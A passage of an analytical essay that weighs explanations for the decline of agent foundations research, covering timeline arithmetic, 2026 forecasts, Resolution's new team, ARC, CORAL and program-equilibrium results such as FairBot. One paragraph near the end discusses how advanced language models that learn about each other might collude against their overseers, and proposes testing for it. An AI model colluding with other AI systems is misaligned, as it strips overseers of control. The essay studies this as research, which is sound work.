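Suppose also that the arrival of dangerous AI follows an exponential distribution. This means that as long as it has not arrived, the chance that it arrives in the next year stays the same. If the median wait is *m* years, there is a one-half chance that it has still not arrived after *m* years, a one-quarter chance after 2*m* years, and so on. The chance that research needing *n* years finishes first is:

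P = 2^(−*n*/*m*)

The 15-year theory finishes first about 31% of the time with a median of nine years, as in MIRI's poll, and about 3% of the time with a median of three years. The table also includes a three-year project, a five-year theory and the 25 years from Soares's example.

| Time the work needs | Median wait of 9 years | Median wait of 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 79% | 50% |
| 5 years | 68% | 31% |
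| 15 years | 31% | 3% |
| 25 years | 15% | 0.3% |

Shorter timelines reduce the expected value of all work, but they reduce it far more for slow work. Suppose a donor thinks that a finished 15-year theory would do five times as much good as the three-year project. With a median timeline of nine years, the theory is worth 5 × 0.31, or about 1.6, and the project 0.8. With a median of three years, the theory is worth about 0.16 and the project 0.5. The donor should then switch to the project, even if they still think the theory is just as important and no harder than before.

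If AI assistance cut the time needed to complete the theory from 15 years to five, the chance of completing it first would rise from 31% to 68% with the longer timeline, and from 3% to 31% with the shorter one.

The example leaves out that nobody knows how long the theory needs or how much of it researchers have already done. Someone who believed in 2013 that it would take 15 years would have thought in 2023 that only five remained. The example also leaves out the possibility that a finished theory turns out to be wrong, and the time engineers would need to apply a correct one. But an unfinished theory might still be useful. Resolution expects that people can apply some of the ideas in agent foundations to existing language models well before the theory reaches its long-term goals.

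The yearly chance of dangerous AI is unlikely to stay constant either. The example also treats the speed of theoretical progress and the arrival of dangerous AI as independent, although better AI would affect both.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters' timelines now differ by more than a decade. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down by a substantial amount. Such an AI would be so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

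Lifland and colleagues' main evidence came from METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that speedup by November. Simple extrapolations from recent trends put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

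The forecast depends heavily on one uncertain measurement. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But others who study the question also see a serious chance of very fast progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, relays a summary of Christiano's view that, unless people slow AI development, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

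Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has longer timelines. In a joint interview with Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed mainly about whether AI systems could keep making AI research much more efficient with a fixed supply of computing power. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that this would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak for that and put the chance at about 20%. His median date for full automation was 2040.

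These forecasts give theory very different chances of finishing in time. With a median of one year, even a five-year theory would finish first only 3% of the time. With a median of 14 years, which matches Erdil's 2040, a 15-year theory would finish first 48% of the time. But the worked example assumes a constant yearly chance of arrival, which does not fit Erdil's view. With a 14-year median, it implies only about a 10% chance of arrival before 2029, half of what he gives for an intelligence explosion by then. He sees considerable danger soon, and probably a long wait if that danger passes. Someone who shares this view has a reason to support both quick work and slow theory.

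### A team that re-formed with less time left

If short timelines alone had made slow theory impractical, the former MIRI researchers should have had even more trouble getting support in 2026 than in 2024. But they formed their new team at Resolution while forecasts were getting shorter. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful for programming that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened slightly again.

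Part of the answer is that different people made the two decisions. Short timelines had not led Demski and Garrabrant to leave agent foundations. MIRI's leaders had withdrawn support, and the new team needed only one organization willing to support it. But Resolution was also planning for short timelines, "say the next 2-3 years". It hired the theorists even though it expected less time than most of MIRI's researchers did in 2023.

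Gillen wrote that the new team's work, like most AI safety work in his opinion, was unlikely to be very useful if someone developed superintelligence soon. Like MIRI, he generally ranked efforts to delay or stop the race toward superintelligence above technical research, but he still saw value in work to "chip away" at the knowledge needed for alignment.

Gillen and MIRI's leaders could therefore agree about timelines but disagree about whether a small chance justified a team. A funder who expects AI soon can still take Gillen's side. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor who gave $25,000 to the group, which supports basic research, explained that such work might be critical if AGI took longer than the donor expected.

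Resolution had a more ambitious reason to support theory. In the worked example, the chance of success depends only on the ratio of the time the theory needs to the median wait. A 15-year theory with a nine-year median has the same 31% chance of being finished in time as a five-year theory with a three-year median. So someone in 2026 who thought AI could make theory three times as fast could be as hopeful as someone in 2023 who expected no such help.

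### Whether AI can speed up theory

The researchers had considered using AI before they joined Resolution. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he was still interested in speeding up safety research with modern AI. One reason the team joined Resolution was to try this, though Gillen was unsure how much it would help.

Resolution pointed to two recent developments. AI coding agents had improved rapidly since late 2025, so they could now run experiments. AI systems had also begun to do research-level mathematics, and had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Resolution planned to combine theory and experiment so that each could expose false progress in the other.

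Resolution also wanted people working on related problems to be in the same building, because groups that share ideas every six months would have only about six exchanges in three years. This directly addresses Soares's problem by shortening the wait between one idea and the next that builds on it. It would help less if each step takes years because someone has to rebuild the basic concepts.

Resolution acknowledged that research involves more than proving clearly stated theorems. It suggested that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and said that AI systems in 2026 could not yet judge what was worth proving as well as the best human researchers. This matters especially for agent foundations, which is largely a search for the right concepts. A fast theorem-prover could have helped with logical induction once someone had thought of describing belief as a market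 in mathematical statements, but it would have saved much less time before then.

The same AI that speeds up theory may also bring superintelligence closer. If it makes theory three times as fast and cuts the median wait for superintelligence to a third, theorists have the same chance of finishing first as they did without it. Their chances improve only if AI speeds up their work more than it speeds up AI development. If AI made theory 1.7 times as fast, the speedup Lifland and colleagues estimate for AI progress, a theory that would otherwise take 15 years would still take almost nine. With a median wait of three years, it would be finished before superintelligence arrived about 13% of the time.

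AI help with alignment could also arrive too late. *Can we safely automate alignment research* raises the possibility that AI will automate AI research first and most other science only later, when little time remains for alignment. The essay also offers some hope, because difficulty in checking AI's work slows AI development as well as alignment research, which gives companies strong incentives to solve the problem.

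Even useful help from AI might not be safe to trust. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that they thought people could not safely hand over to AI systems, and Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Theorists might avoid this danger by using AI only for steps they can check themselves, such as proving a theorem they have already stated, but that would limit how much time they save.

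Resolution itself was not confident that automation would work in time, even with AI systems that were not trying to deceive anyone. Its plan gives a reason to support theory despite short timelines, but it depends on a speed-up that nobody has yet measured for this kind of research.

### What a pause would make possible

A pause in AI development would give theorists more time without requiring them to work faster. In the worked example, if a ten-year pause began immediately and the theorists worked through it, they would have five of their 15 years of work left when AI development resumed. With a median wait of three years after that, their chance of finishing first would rise from 3% to 31%, the same as if AI had cut the work to five years.

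Some readers of the newsletter in which MIRI announced the closure thought that campaigning for a pause was a reason to keep the theorists. One wrote that delaying AI by a year would achieve little if nobody did useful alignment research in that year, so people should try to maximize the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of new insights. The supporter who drafted an open letter against the closure similarly wanted theorists to be ready for any period when AI could help with research but was not yet too dangerous.

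In his reply, Bensinger divided possible projects by whether they were alignment work and whether they would be valuable without a pause or only with one. He said MIRI was open to all four kinds. A reader then asked which alignment projects might be good enough to count, and nobody gave an example. It therefore remained unclear whether MIRI thought a pause would make agent foundations worthwhile.

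A reader of MIRI's strategy update argued that people should start building up research on copying human brains before a pause in AI development, so that trained researchers would be ready when it began. This would matter less, the reader added, if the pause were indefinite, because there would be time to train them later. The same reasoning applies to theory. MIRI wanted a halt lasting "a very long time", and its most senior researchers hoped to use it to make people smarter before they returned to alignment. On that plan, losing a few years of agent foundations now would do little harm. If governments managed only a short pause, theorists would need to be ready from the first day.

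People who expect a pause to be brief or fragile therefore have a stronger case for preserving the team. But that case still depends on a pause happening, which MIRI thought unlikely. Christiano also called for a pause in November 2026, as did Lifland and colleagues, so not everyone who expects AI very soon concludes that the remaining time should go to quick technical work.

### Fear and vague deadlines

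Ngo thinks short timelines also affect research through fear. In his view, people who feel they must save the world or have an impact soon are so afraid of failing that they consider too few possibilities. He gives the example of people who worry about short timelines without working out which event they expect to happen soon.

When MIRI closed the team, it cited "relevant timeframes" but did not specify what event would end them. Lifland and colleagues predicted when AI would replace human AI researchers, while Erdil predicted when AI would automate everything people do. The choice of event matters because a theory that comes too late to help train the first superhuman AI researcher might still arrive in time to help that system build a safe successor.

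Ngo also criticizes people in the field for thinking too much about the effect of their own choices and too little about what everyone should do. Each researcher who expects AI soon may have a good reason to leave slow work. But if they all leave and AI takes longer than they expected, nobody will have made progress on that work.

Fear could make theory research shrink more than the forecasts justify, particularly among people whose median forecast is closer to nine years than to three. It is hard to establish how often this happens, because a frightened researcher and one who has carefully calculated the odds may both leave for quicker work and give the same reason.

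## Which observations would tell the explanations apart

An observation distinguishes two explanations only if it is much more likely under one than under the other. Researchers who left theory for different reasons may describe their choice in the same words, so their accounts are not enough to show which explanation is right.

### Measuring the strength of an observation

To compare explanations A and B, divide the probability of the observation if A is true by its probability if B is true. The result is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the old odds by it gives the new ones:

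new odds of A over B = old odds × P(observation | A) / P(observation | B)

MIRI had about two years' spending in reserve when it closed its agent foundations team. This helps to distinguish two explanations for the closure: that its leaders thought theory would take too long, and that MIRI was short of money. Suppose an institute that closes a team for the first reason has a 50% chance of holding reserves that large, and one that closes a team for the second reason has a 10% chance. The reserves would then be five times as likely under the first explanation. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should now favor the first by 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. Someone who began by favoring the second by 4 to 1 should now favor the first by 5 to 4, or 56%.

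These percentages are guesses, but the direction does not depend on their exact values. If the 10% were 20%, the ratio would still be 2.5.

Other facts are much weaker evidence. MIRI's leaders said they had lost hope in the team's work, but they would probably have said so whether they thought the problems were too hard or there was too little time. If the remark is 90% likely either way, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the remark does not favor either explanation.

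It is also easy to count the same fact twice. MIRI dropped a planned fundraiser in 2024 because its reserves were large. Someone who multiplied the odds by 5 for the reserves and again for the dropped fundraiser would reach 25 to 1, though both reflect the size of the reserves. The ratio also concerns only MIRI's decision, so it doesn't explain why newcomers elsewhere chose other subjects.

### What each explanation predicts

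The table lists what one would expect to see if each explanation were the main cause.

| Explanation | What people cut first | Funds at the time | Open and closed work | What revives the work | Fit with trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems too hard | Problems with the fewest results | Any level | Both stall | A new idea | Poor, if minds have no simple theory |
| Too little money | Whatever donors value least | Low | Open work may last longer, because donors can judge it | Money | No prediction |
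| Deep learning made it irrelevant | Theory of idealized agents, but not theory of networks | Any level | No difference | Results that apply to networks | Poor |
| Secrecy and mistakes | Closed or badly run projects | Any level | Open work lasts longer | Openness and better management | No prediction |
| Short timelines | The slowest work | Any level | No difference | Longer timelines or faster research | No prediction |

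The state of the funds distinguishes the money explanation from the other four, but not those four from each other. The survival of open work is also weaker evidence than it seems, since MIRI's private project may have ended first only because it was riskier.

The revival at Resolution does not distinguish the funding explanation from the timelines explanation, because the grant arrived together with the hope that AI would speed up theory. A cleaner test would change only one of these factors. If forecasters moved their dates five years later and theory groups then grew without any new donor, that would be good evidence that short timelines had been holding them back.

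Trends in theoretical research on neural networks could separate the deep-learning explanation from the timelines explanation. This research should have kept growing if people left agent foundations because it described idealized agents, but if they left because theory is slow, they should also have left the slow theoretical work on neural networks.

### Theory about neural networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does theoretical work in public, as MIRI's agent foundations team did, but it studies neural networks. Paul Christiano returned as its executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that ARC was hiring and would probably grow rapidly over the next few months.

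ARC wants to predict what a network will do by analyzing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of running it many times. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of catching it. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any kind of network, some method can estimate average behavior from the weights at least as well as random testing can.

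*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by an ARC researcher, reports a method that beats random testing on multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest networks. ARC's Jacob Hilton explains in a talk, *Low probability estimation*, that this work uses networks with random weights, so it does not yet cover trained networks. Still, an ARC researcher who first came as an intern in 2022 wrote that the group had never progressed faster than in 2025.

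ARC's growth shows that short timelines need not end a theory program. Christiano thinks superintelligence could come very soon, but he passed up other work to lead ARC. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If they do, he expects that people could delay AI by months or years at most and would spend much of that time on immediate threats, so he wants researchers to do some of the thinking in advance. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and says its work over the next few years might, for example, cut overall risk from 20% to 19.6%.

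Dewey gave MIRI's theoretical work similar odds in 2017 and was reluctant to expand it. The two were estimating different things, but long odds alone evidently do not determine whether someone will support theoretical work.

A defender of the timelines explanation can reply that ARC's work is less serial than MIRI's. The researcher who described the method for perceptrons calls this type of work "extremely parallelizable". One academic can extend the method to transformers, the networks behind language models, while another studies a different kind of computation. Soares's argument implies that such theory should survive short timelines better than agent foundations. ARC's work is therefore evidence only against the simpler claim that people drop all theory when they expect AI soon.

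ARC's growth also fits the deep-learning explanation, since ARC studies neural networks, and the secrecy explanation, since it publishes. Its director believes in its research, while MIRI's leaders had stopped believing in theirs. Nobody can tell from ARC alone which of these differences from MIRI mattered.

Christiano thinks that if ARC's technical bet fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. The difficulty of the research would explain such a failure better than secrecy, a lack of money or a focus on idealized agents, because ARC would have been publishing, growing and studying networks at the time.

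### A small program with several funders

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is more like MIRI's work. It is public, small and mathematical, and much of it is about idealized learners. Kosoy first described it in 2018 and updated the description in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), consists of her and Alex Appel.

Kosoy writes in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* that the group spent about $400,000 in a year. The money came from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, MIRI, and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a draw decides who chooses the recipient. Kosoy appealed for money to hire a third researcher for about a year but raised nothing.

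The group has continued to publish. Kosoy posted work on infra-Bayesian versions of the slot-machine problem in May 2024 and a paper on infra-Bayesian decision-making in April 2025. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* also lists a call for people to mentor in January 2026.

CORAL and MIRI's team worked on similarly hard problems while deep learning advanced and expected AI timelines shortened. One clear difference is that CORAL had several funders and no parent institute that could close it. CORAL's survival suggests that hard problems and short timelines ended MIRI's team only because its future depended on two people who found them discouraging.

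CORAL may be small because it lacks money, since it had a specific job to offer and nobody paid for it. But one unsuccessful appeal is weak evidence, because donors may have doubted the research or never seen the page. Kosoy also warned that she might not find a suitable researcher, or might hire someone who wasn't skilled enough. If a donor now paid for several such posts and they stayed empty, the main shortage would be of suitable researchers.

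Kosoy's agenda could also help show whether deep learning made this kind of theory irrelevant. Part of it studies how learners can exploit the fact that complicated things are often built from simpler parts, and she thinks this work may explain why deep learning generalizes so well. If the theory correctly predicted which tasks a new kind of network would learn from few examples, before anyone had trained such a network, the deep-learning explanation would be much less convincing.

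### Theory in universities

Academics study some of the same idealized agents without depending on an alignment institute. One example is program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player chooses a program to play the game for them, and the programs can read each other's source code. In 2014 Christiano, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and three others used Löb's theorem to design programs that cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players normally do better by defecting.

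One of their programs, FairBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains how they escape:

1. Let φ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If φ has a proof, each FairBot will find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes φ true.
3. The proof system can follow this reasoning, so it proves □φ → φ.
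4. By Löb's theorem, it also proves φ.
5. Each FairBot therefore finds its proof and cooperates.

Löb's theorem stops a proof-based agent from trusting its successors, but it also lets two agents cooperate after reading each other's code. A FairBot cannot be exploited, because it cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will too.

This line of work is active. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives the FairBot result, and *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) cites the 2014 paper. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent project in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They work at ETH Zürich, Oxford, Toronto and other institutions, so the subject does not depend on a single employer the way MIRI's agenda largely did.

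Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that know only part of their opponent's code. They measured transparency from 0, where a program learns nothing about its opponent's identity, to 1, where it learns exactly which program it faces. They also varied how confident a program had to be that it faced a suitable partner before it cooperated. In one series that required 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 every simulated population ended up cooperating fully.

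The theory predicts that advanced language models will cooperate more as they learn more about each other, which could let them collude against the people overseeing them. Researchers could test this by varying what models know about each other. A gradual rise in cooperation would be weak evidence for the theory, since many people would expect it anyway. A sudden jump that came later for more cautious models would be much stronger evidence, because few other theories predict it.

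Research on causal models of agents has also been productive. Levine describes Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent that adapts well to many changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. A thermostat hasn't learned this, so if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will keep chilling a room that is already too cold.

These subjects are idealized, public and mathematically demanding, and people still choose to study them. That is evidence against the claim that deep learning drove everyone away from idealized agents. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the problems were too hard, because academics can choose problems that are already stated exactly. Program equilibrium has had an exact statement since 2004, but there is still no agreed statement of corrigibility.

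### AI-generated mathematics as a test

AI's success in mathematics can help test whether agent foundations lacked proofs or the right concepts. If the field lacked only proofs, AI systems should now be able to solve many of the problems its researchers left open. The main problems should stay unsolved, even with faster proofs, if the researchers lacked the right concepts.

AI solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026. In May it disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* called this the first AI proof that the top mathematics journal would probably have published if people had done it alone. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that in July AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about when polynomial equations can be reversed.

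Both problems had been stated exactly before AI systems attempted them. Even in pure mathematics, someone has to supply such statements. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public list of Erdős's problems, had to work out the most sensible version where Erdős had been unclear. The Decoder reported Bloom's comment that AI's solutions to the unit distance problem and another problem, about 50 years old, had required "no big new theories". Bloom was describing two results, not the limits of what AI can do. But agent foundations may need new theories, so those two successes are weak evidence that AI can solve its problems.

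There is no known case of AI solving a central agent foundations problem by itself. The nearest case comes from Duclaux and colleagues, who answered a question that Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had asked in 2022 about two programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma:

- DupocBot, a version of FairBot with a time limit, cooperates if it finds a proof of at most *k* symbols that its opponent will cooperate. Otherwise it defects.
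- CupodBot defects if it finds a proof of at most *k* symbols that its opponent will defect. Otherwise it cooperates.

To work out what happens when they meet, Duclaux and colleagues swapped the words "cooperate" and "defect":

1. Swapping the two words everywhere in DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and the reverse.
2. Their proof system treats the two words alike, so any proof is still valid after the swap and has the same length.
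3. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot will cooperate, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot will defect. The swap turns each of these statements into the other, so both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would then have proved that CupodBot cooperates, which would be false, and the system proves only true statements.
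5. So both searches fail. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever *k* is.

The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the computer-checkable version, which took about two months and runs to about 159,000 lines.

Critch, Dennis and Russell had left the proof system unspecified. Duclaux and colleagues chose one whose axioms stay the same when the two actions are swapped, and their answer holds for that system. This symmetry made the proof short and easy, which is some evidence that choosing definitions was the harder part. But this was a small problem in a part of the subject that was already unusually precise.

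Duclaux and colleagues could not settle every pairing of programs. When a program has checked every proof of up to *k* symbols and found nothing, another program may need to prove that the search failed in order to predict what the first will do. Nobody knows in general how long such a proof must be. For example, one of their programs cooperates with every opponent except CupodBot. It will therefore cooperate with DupocBot, but DupocBot may not be able to prove this within its limit on proof length. DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

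Levine states two other open problems precisely. One is how much longer the proof that Löb's theorem guarantees can be than the proof it starts from. A good answer could help determine how long two FairBots with a time limit must search before they are sure to cooperate. The other is how many of an agent's choices an observer must see to recover its causal model of the world.

Few people may have asked AI to solve such problems, so the fact that they are still open shows little. The mathematician Terence Tao writes that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can trigger a massive AI effort to solve it (quoted in Willison 2026). Problems that few people have heard of are less likely to attract such an effort.

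An open problem is stronger evidence of missing definitions if a serious AI attempt to solve it has failed than if probably no one has tried. Suppose that a serious attempt would succeed 80% of the time if the problem lacked only a proof, and 5% of the time if it lacked the right definitions. If there is only a 10% chance that anyone has made an attempt, the problem is 92% likely to be open in the first case and 99.5% likely in the second. The likelihood ratio is 1.08, which is almost no evidence either way. If a serious attempt has failed, the probabilities are 20% and 95%, and the ratio is almost 5.

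A fair test would give AI equal time on precise problems, such as Levine's, and on vague ones, such as corrigibility. For the vague problems, the AI would have to propose definitions, which experts could judge without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The experts could also check how the definitions handle cases such as the choice between $5 and $10. If AI solved the precise problems but nobody adopted its definitions, the program probably lacked concepts. If AI also produced good definitions, the work was possible and people had just been slow. If AI failed at the precise problems while solving similar ones in other fields, even the proofs were harder than they looked.

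Working on proofs can also improve definitions, and the reverse. At ARC, the matching sampling principle produced many concrete problems, and work on those clarified the researchers' broader ideas. ARC still has no clear definition of "mechanistic", the word it uses for its whole approach. It also hopes to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, but nobody has stated this as an exact conjecture. Levine notes a similar gap in the study of agency, where there is no agreed account of what increases from a thermostat to a chess engine to a person. Even if the field mainly lacks good definitions, AI could help if it lets researchers find the flaws in a bad one within days.

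### What Resolution's first years would show

The explanations make different predictions about the former MIRI researchers' new team at Resolution over its first two or three years.

| Explanation | What the team's record would look like |
|---|---|
| Problems too hard | New theorems about beliefs and concepts, but little on choice or correction, however many people join |
| Too little money | More results per researcher once they stop applying for grants, and many good applicants |
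| Deep learning made it irrelevant | Good theorems that Resolution's other teams never use |
| Secrecy and mistakes | Faster progress as outsiders find errors, extend results and join |
| Short timelines | Growth if AI makes theory much faster, and a loss of support if forecasts shorten without such a speed-up |

If the team succeeds, supporters of the money, secrecy and timelines explanations could all say they were right, because many things changed at once. The team now has a large funder, new colleagues and better AI tools. Resolution also plans to publish openly and quickly by default, after checking whether results could be misused, and hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

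A failure would be easier to interpret. If the team has enough money, publishes freely and still makes no progress on choice and correction, something besides a lack of money and openness must have held the program back.

If the team at Resolution succeeds, comparing it with other groups would help explain why. CORAL's researchers can use similar AI tools but have much less money. If both groups speed up about equally, the tools are the likely cause. If only the team at Resolution speeds up, money or the new colleagues probably made the difference.

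Resolution's hiring could show whether the earlier contraction did lasting damage. Resolution believes that a shortage of experienced researchers already limits how quickly the wider alignment field can use its money. It does not currently plan to recruit people who need much mentoring, although Gillen wants to add some later. If Resolution can pay for posts but not fill them, this would support Ngo's claim that later funding cannot make up for a lack of funding when the field was young.

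The deep-learning explanation needs a different test. One of the team's projects builds on condensation, Eisenstat's theory of concepts. Another group at Resolution might use condensation to predict where a network stores a certain concept, then change that part of the network to check the prediction. If condensation predicted this better than existing methods do, it would be hard to argue that theories of idealized agents are irrelevant to trained networks.

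### Records that would settle the past

MIRI could answer some of the remaining questions from its own files. A list of who worked on each program each year would show how many people moved from agent foundations to the 2017 research push. A budget for each program would show whether the team's funding fell before 2024.

Internal memos from before the closure could help show whether it was due to the difficulty of the work or to short timelines, especially if they record what would have changed the leaders' minds. If the leaders wrote that they would have kept the team had they expected AI in 2060, timelines were decisive. If they would have closed it anyway, they had probably concluded that the work was failing. An interviewer could still ask them, but a memo from the time would be better evidence, since people tend to remember their past reasons as more consistent than they were. Taylor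 and Soares already remember the rules about secret projects differently.

Funders' records of rejected applications would also show how many theorists wanted to continue but could not. The comments on those applications would show whether reviewers had doubts about the subject, the applicant or the time left to do the work.

Agent foundations' share of the field declined mostly because people entering the field chose other subjects. Interviewers could ask researchers who entered alignment between 2015 and 2024 which subjects they had considered, what job offers they had, and what they had read about MIRI before they chose. If few had heard of MIRI's pessimism, it cannot explain many of their choices. If many had wanted to do theory but found no paid post, money mattered more than MIRI's own accounts suggest. Interviewers would do best to ask these questions before mentioning any explanation,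 so that people do not just repeat the one they find most plausible.

### Causes that fed one another

Even complete records might not show how much each cause contributed, because some causes strengthened each other. Slow progress helped produce the poor review of 2016. The review limited MIRI's funding and may have discouraged recruits, and a shortage of recruits would have slowed progress further. Someone who studied only the later years might blame the shortage of recruits, although that shortage was partly a result of earlier slow progress.

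The effects of difficulty and short timelines also interact, so the field's decline can't be divided between them. In the worked example of a race between theory and AI, raising the time the theory needs from five years to 15 lowers its chance of finishing first from 68% to 31%. Cutting the median wait for AI from nine years to three has the same effect. Making both changes lowers the chance to 3%.

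The total loss is 65 percentage points. Someone who counts the effect of difficulty first will attribute 37 points to difficulty and 28 to short timelines, and someone who counts short timelines first will swap the two numbers. They agree on every fact, so no further evidence can settle which of them is right.

Suppose an institute's leaders will support a team as long as it has at least a 30% chance of finishing its theory before advanced AI arrives. The team would keep its support if progress were slow or if AI were coming soon, but not if both were true. Either faster progress or a later arrival of AI would have saved the team, so it would be wrong to name only slow progress or only AI's early arrival as the cause.
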